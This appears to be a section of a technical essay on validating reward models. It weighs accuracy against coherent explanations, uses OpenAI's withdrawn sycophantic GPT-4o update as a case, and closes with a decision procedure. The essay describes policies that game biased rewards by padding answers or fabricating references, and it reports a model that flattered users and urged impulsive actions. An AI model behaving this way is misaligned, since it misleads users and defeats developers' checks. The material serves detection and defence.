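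Suppose a reward model usually prefers longer responses, and padding a response raises its score. The hypothesis that it rewards length explains both observations, while the hypothesis that it rewards thoroughness explains only the first. With Thagard's default settings, ECHO accepts the length hypothesis, which settles at an activation of about 0.51, and rejects the thoroughness hypothesis, which settles at about −0.17.

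It is unclear whether anyone has computed this measure for a reward model. Rationale consistency, the fidelity score in *R-Align* and a rubric's agreement with a reward model measure other things. ECHO could help a validator choose between explanations of a reward model, but it couldn't determine whether rewarding length is a good idea. Someone also has to specify for ECHO which hypotheses explain which observations, and its answer is only as reliable as those judgements.

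### The case for accuracy

Held-out accuracy is easy to measure, and anyone who runs the same reward model on the same pairs should get the same figure. Measuring it doesn't require deciding what an internal feature means or whether a reason is a good one. Two validators who disagree about those questions can still agree that one reward model matched 760 of 1,000 choices and another matched 740.

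However, this independence begins only after people have chosen the test's prompts, its responses and whose preferences count. Sodhi and colleagues' rubrics for OpenAI's two chat reward models differed on whether to accept a user's premise, so choosing between general users' labels and experts' labels partly means choosing between those standards, and the accuracy figure can't justify that choice.

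A deeper argument for accuracy is that human preferences may have no simple or consistent explanation. Even if each person is perfectly consistent, a group may not be, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank a brief, a detailed and a friendly answer as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Detailed | Friendly |
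| 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Brief |
| 3 | Friendly | Brief | Detailed |

Suppose two-thirds of users prefer brief answers to detailed ones, two-thirds prefer detailed answers to friendly ones, and two-thirds prefer friendly answers to brief ones. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can match the majority on at most two of the three pairs, and so at most 56% of individual choices. A model that scores each pair separately can match the majority on all three, and so 67% of individual choices. Requiring the model to rank answers consistently would therefore lower its maximum accuracy by 11 percentage points.

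The extra accuracy isn't much use for training, though, because circular verdicts leave the policy with no best answer to learn. An explanation that separated the three groups would be more useful, since the developer could then train a reward model for each group or have the chatbot ask users what they want. Real disagreements may be just as systematic. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users liked an informal tone, while raters in another dataset disliked it. A coherent set of reasons can be complex, and not everyone has to share it, but it must include when each reason applies.

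### The case for coherence

Optimisation moves the policy away from the responses that were tested, so Cox's objection applies to training. A validator who knows that a reward model gives points for unchecked references can predict that the policy will produce fabricated references, even if no test pair contains one.

A reward model can also gain accuracy by copying annotators' mistakes. Suppose annotators choose the worse response in 10% of pairs because it flatters them, and the better one in all the others. A reward model that always picks the better response is 90% accurate, while one that has learned to reward flattery in those pairs is 100% accurate.

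These arguments depend on the validator having the right explanation, and a plausible explanation can be false. In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, for example, the dates that had changed many of GPT-4o's verdicts never appeared in its reasons. An explanation should count as evidence only if it correctly predicts how an edit will change the scores of new responses.

A true explanation can also reveal that a reward model scores responses for bad reasons. Proof that it favours padding is a reason to repair or reject it, even if that makes it easy to explain. Good reasons don't guarantee useful scores either, as Razin and colleagues showed with a reward model that was accurate but made training slow.

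Accuracy should count for more when the labels are good and the policy will keep producing responses similar to those in the preference data. Coherence should count for more when training will change the policy a lot or the annotators share a known bias, provided that someone has tested the explanation of what the reward model learned.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of why it hadn't caught the problem.

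Before launch, the company's tests on fixed sets of maths, coding and chat prompts generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who had the update with those of other users. Based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, users seemed to like the new version.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but didn't measure it in any pre-launch test. It chose to rely on its good figures despite the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

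The update also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply one point below an honest one, and the user-feedback signal scores it three points above. With 70% of the weight on the main signal and 30% on user feedback, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher overall (−0.7 + 0.9), even though the main signal still favors the honest one. A developer who validates each signal separately would miss this, so the reward to test is the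 combined one that the policy will receive.

The A/B test was also a poor check on the new signal, because both relied on users' immediate approval. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the test then shows that users like the more flattering model. Checking a reward signal requires evidence that doesn't share its bias.

The episode is weaker evidence about reward models in particular. OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for any of its reward signals, describes its account of the causes as an early assessment, and doesn't report an experiment with the feedback signal removed. The testers' unease didn't explain the problem either, and a specific test, such as asking the same question with and without the user's opinion, would have been much harder to overrule. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block launches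 over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

### An invented choice between two reward models

Suppose a developer has two reward models. Model A matches 76% of held-out preferences and model B matches 74%. The held-out responses contain almost no padding, so the developer pads the worse response in pairs that each model ranked correctly. Model A now ranks the padded response higher in 30% of these pairs, and model B does so in 5%.

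A's lead on 1,000 held-out pairs could be noise, and a paired comparison would show how likely that is. The difference in flip rates is much clearer. With 200 padded pairs for each model, it would be 25 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

If the worse response in every pair were padded, A would be right on 76% × 0.70 = 53% of pairs and B on 74% × 0.95 = 70%. If only a share q of pairs had a padded worse response, the accuracies in percent would be

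A: 76 − 22.8q

B: 74 − 3.7q

These are equal when q is about 0.10. Model A is therefore more accurate as long as fewer than about one pair in ten has a worse response that is padded. (This leaves out pairs in which the better response is the padded one, where A's bias would help it.)

#### Best-of-4

Suppose the initial policy pads 2% of its responses. In about 4% of random pairs, exactly one response is padded. Even if the padded response were always the worse one, model A would still be ahead by just over a point. With best-of-4, only 8% of prompts would have a padded candidate, and this share stays the same however long the developer uses the system because the policy never changes. Model A is a reasonable choice, although its advantage is small.

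That could change with more candidates. With best-of-64, 73% of prompts would have at least one padded response, so A could pick one much more often.

#### Long reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make padding more common. Suppose padding adds 0.5 points to any response's score under A and 0.05 points under B, and β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, is 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the odds of padding by e^(0.5/0.1), or 148, under A and by e^(0.05/0.1), or 1.6, under B, according to the formula from Rafailov and colleagues. If the initial policy pads 2% of its responses, the policy trained with A would pad 75% and the one trained with B about 3%.

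Model B is therefore the safer choice for long training. A β of 1 would keep padding at about 3% even with A, but it would also limit how much the policy could learn from A's accurate scores. These results depend on the size of the score change, which can't be inferred from the flip rate alone, so the developer should measure both.

#### The test that would settle it

Model B might still have a worse bias that nobody has tested for, or its scores might vary so little that the policy hardly learns. More held-out pairs wouldn't show whether either is true, and more padding tests would only confirm what the developer already knows.

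The most useful further test is a short trial of reinforcement learning with each model, using the same starting policy and settings. The developer should save both policies at several points and have people compare their responses without knowing which policy wrote them. Detecting a policy that wins 60% of the time usually takes about 200 comparisons, and detecting one that wins 55% takes about 800. The judges should check the content carefully, because judges who like long answers would repeat A's mistake. Some prompts should have checkable answers, and the developer should track length, confidence and agreement with the user in case training with B has made one of these worse.

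If a trial is too expensive, the developer could have people judge the responses that each reward model picks from a few hundred candidates. This would cost much less and still expose a preference for padding, but it wouldn't show what new kinds of responses a policy might learn to write.

### A decision procedure

The order matters because an explanation is worth judging only after it has been tested, and a demanding trial is worth running only on reward models that pass the easier checks.

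1. **Decide what the reward model is for.** Choosing among a few responses from a fixed policy is much safer than long training. Before looking at any results, write down which properties the reward should and should not depend on. If several signals will make up the reward, test the combination.

2. **Measure accuracy.** Count it as high if the reward model is within sampling error of the best candidate on the pairs they share, and isn't much worse in any domain that the policy will face. Compare it with the ceiling set by disagreement among annotators, since 74% may be close to the best possible.

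3. **Measure coherence.** Propose reasons for the scores, using features, rubrics such as ARGO's or the model's own rationales, and test them by editing new responses. Reasons that don't predict the changes in score count for nothing. Count coherence as high only if the reasons that survive account for most of the large score gaps and people who know the purpose of the policy consider them good.

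4. **If accuracy and coherence are both low, reject the reward model.** Better data or a stronger starting model will probably help more than further explanation. As with Breiman's logistic regression, the reasons behind a weak model's scores may be a poor guide to anything else.

5. **If accuracy is low and coherence is high, check the labels.** Give experts a sample of the pairs on which the model and the annotators disagree, without revealing which response either preferred. If the experts mostly side with the model, the labels are at fault and the model may be usable after a test on better ones. If they side with the annotators, the model is missing something that matters, and their explanations may help identify it. Until the developer has fixed that, the model is more useful as a check on another reward model than as the only source of reward.

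6. **If accuracy is high and coherence is low, find out why before training.** When the scores follow a known bad reason, train several versions with different seeds to see whether an equally accurate one avoids it. If they all share the problem, correct the labels or the model and repeat the tests, accepting some loss of accuracy on the original labels if those labels contain the bias. When nobody can explain the scores at all, best-of-n with a small n and a familiar policy is still reasonable, with regular human checks. Long reinforcement learning is not, unless a short trial turns out well.

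7. **If accuracy and coherence are both high, run a short trial anyway.** Check that the scores vary enough over the policy's own responses, then compare the reward with independent judgements of quality as training proceeds. Stop if the reward keeps rising while quality falls, whatever the earlier tests showed. Then collect labels on the new responses and return to step 2.
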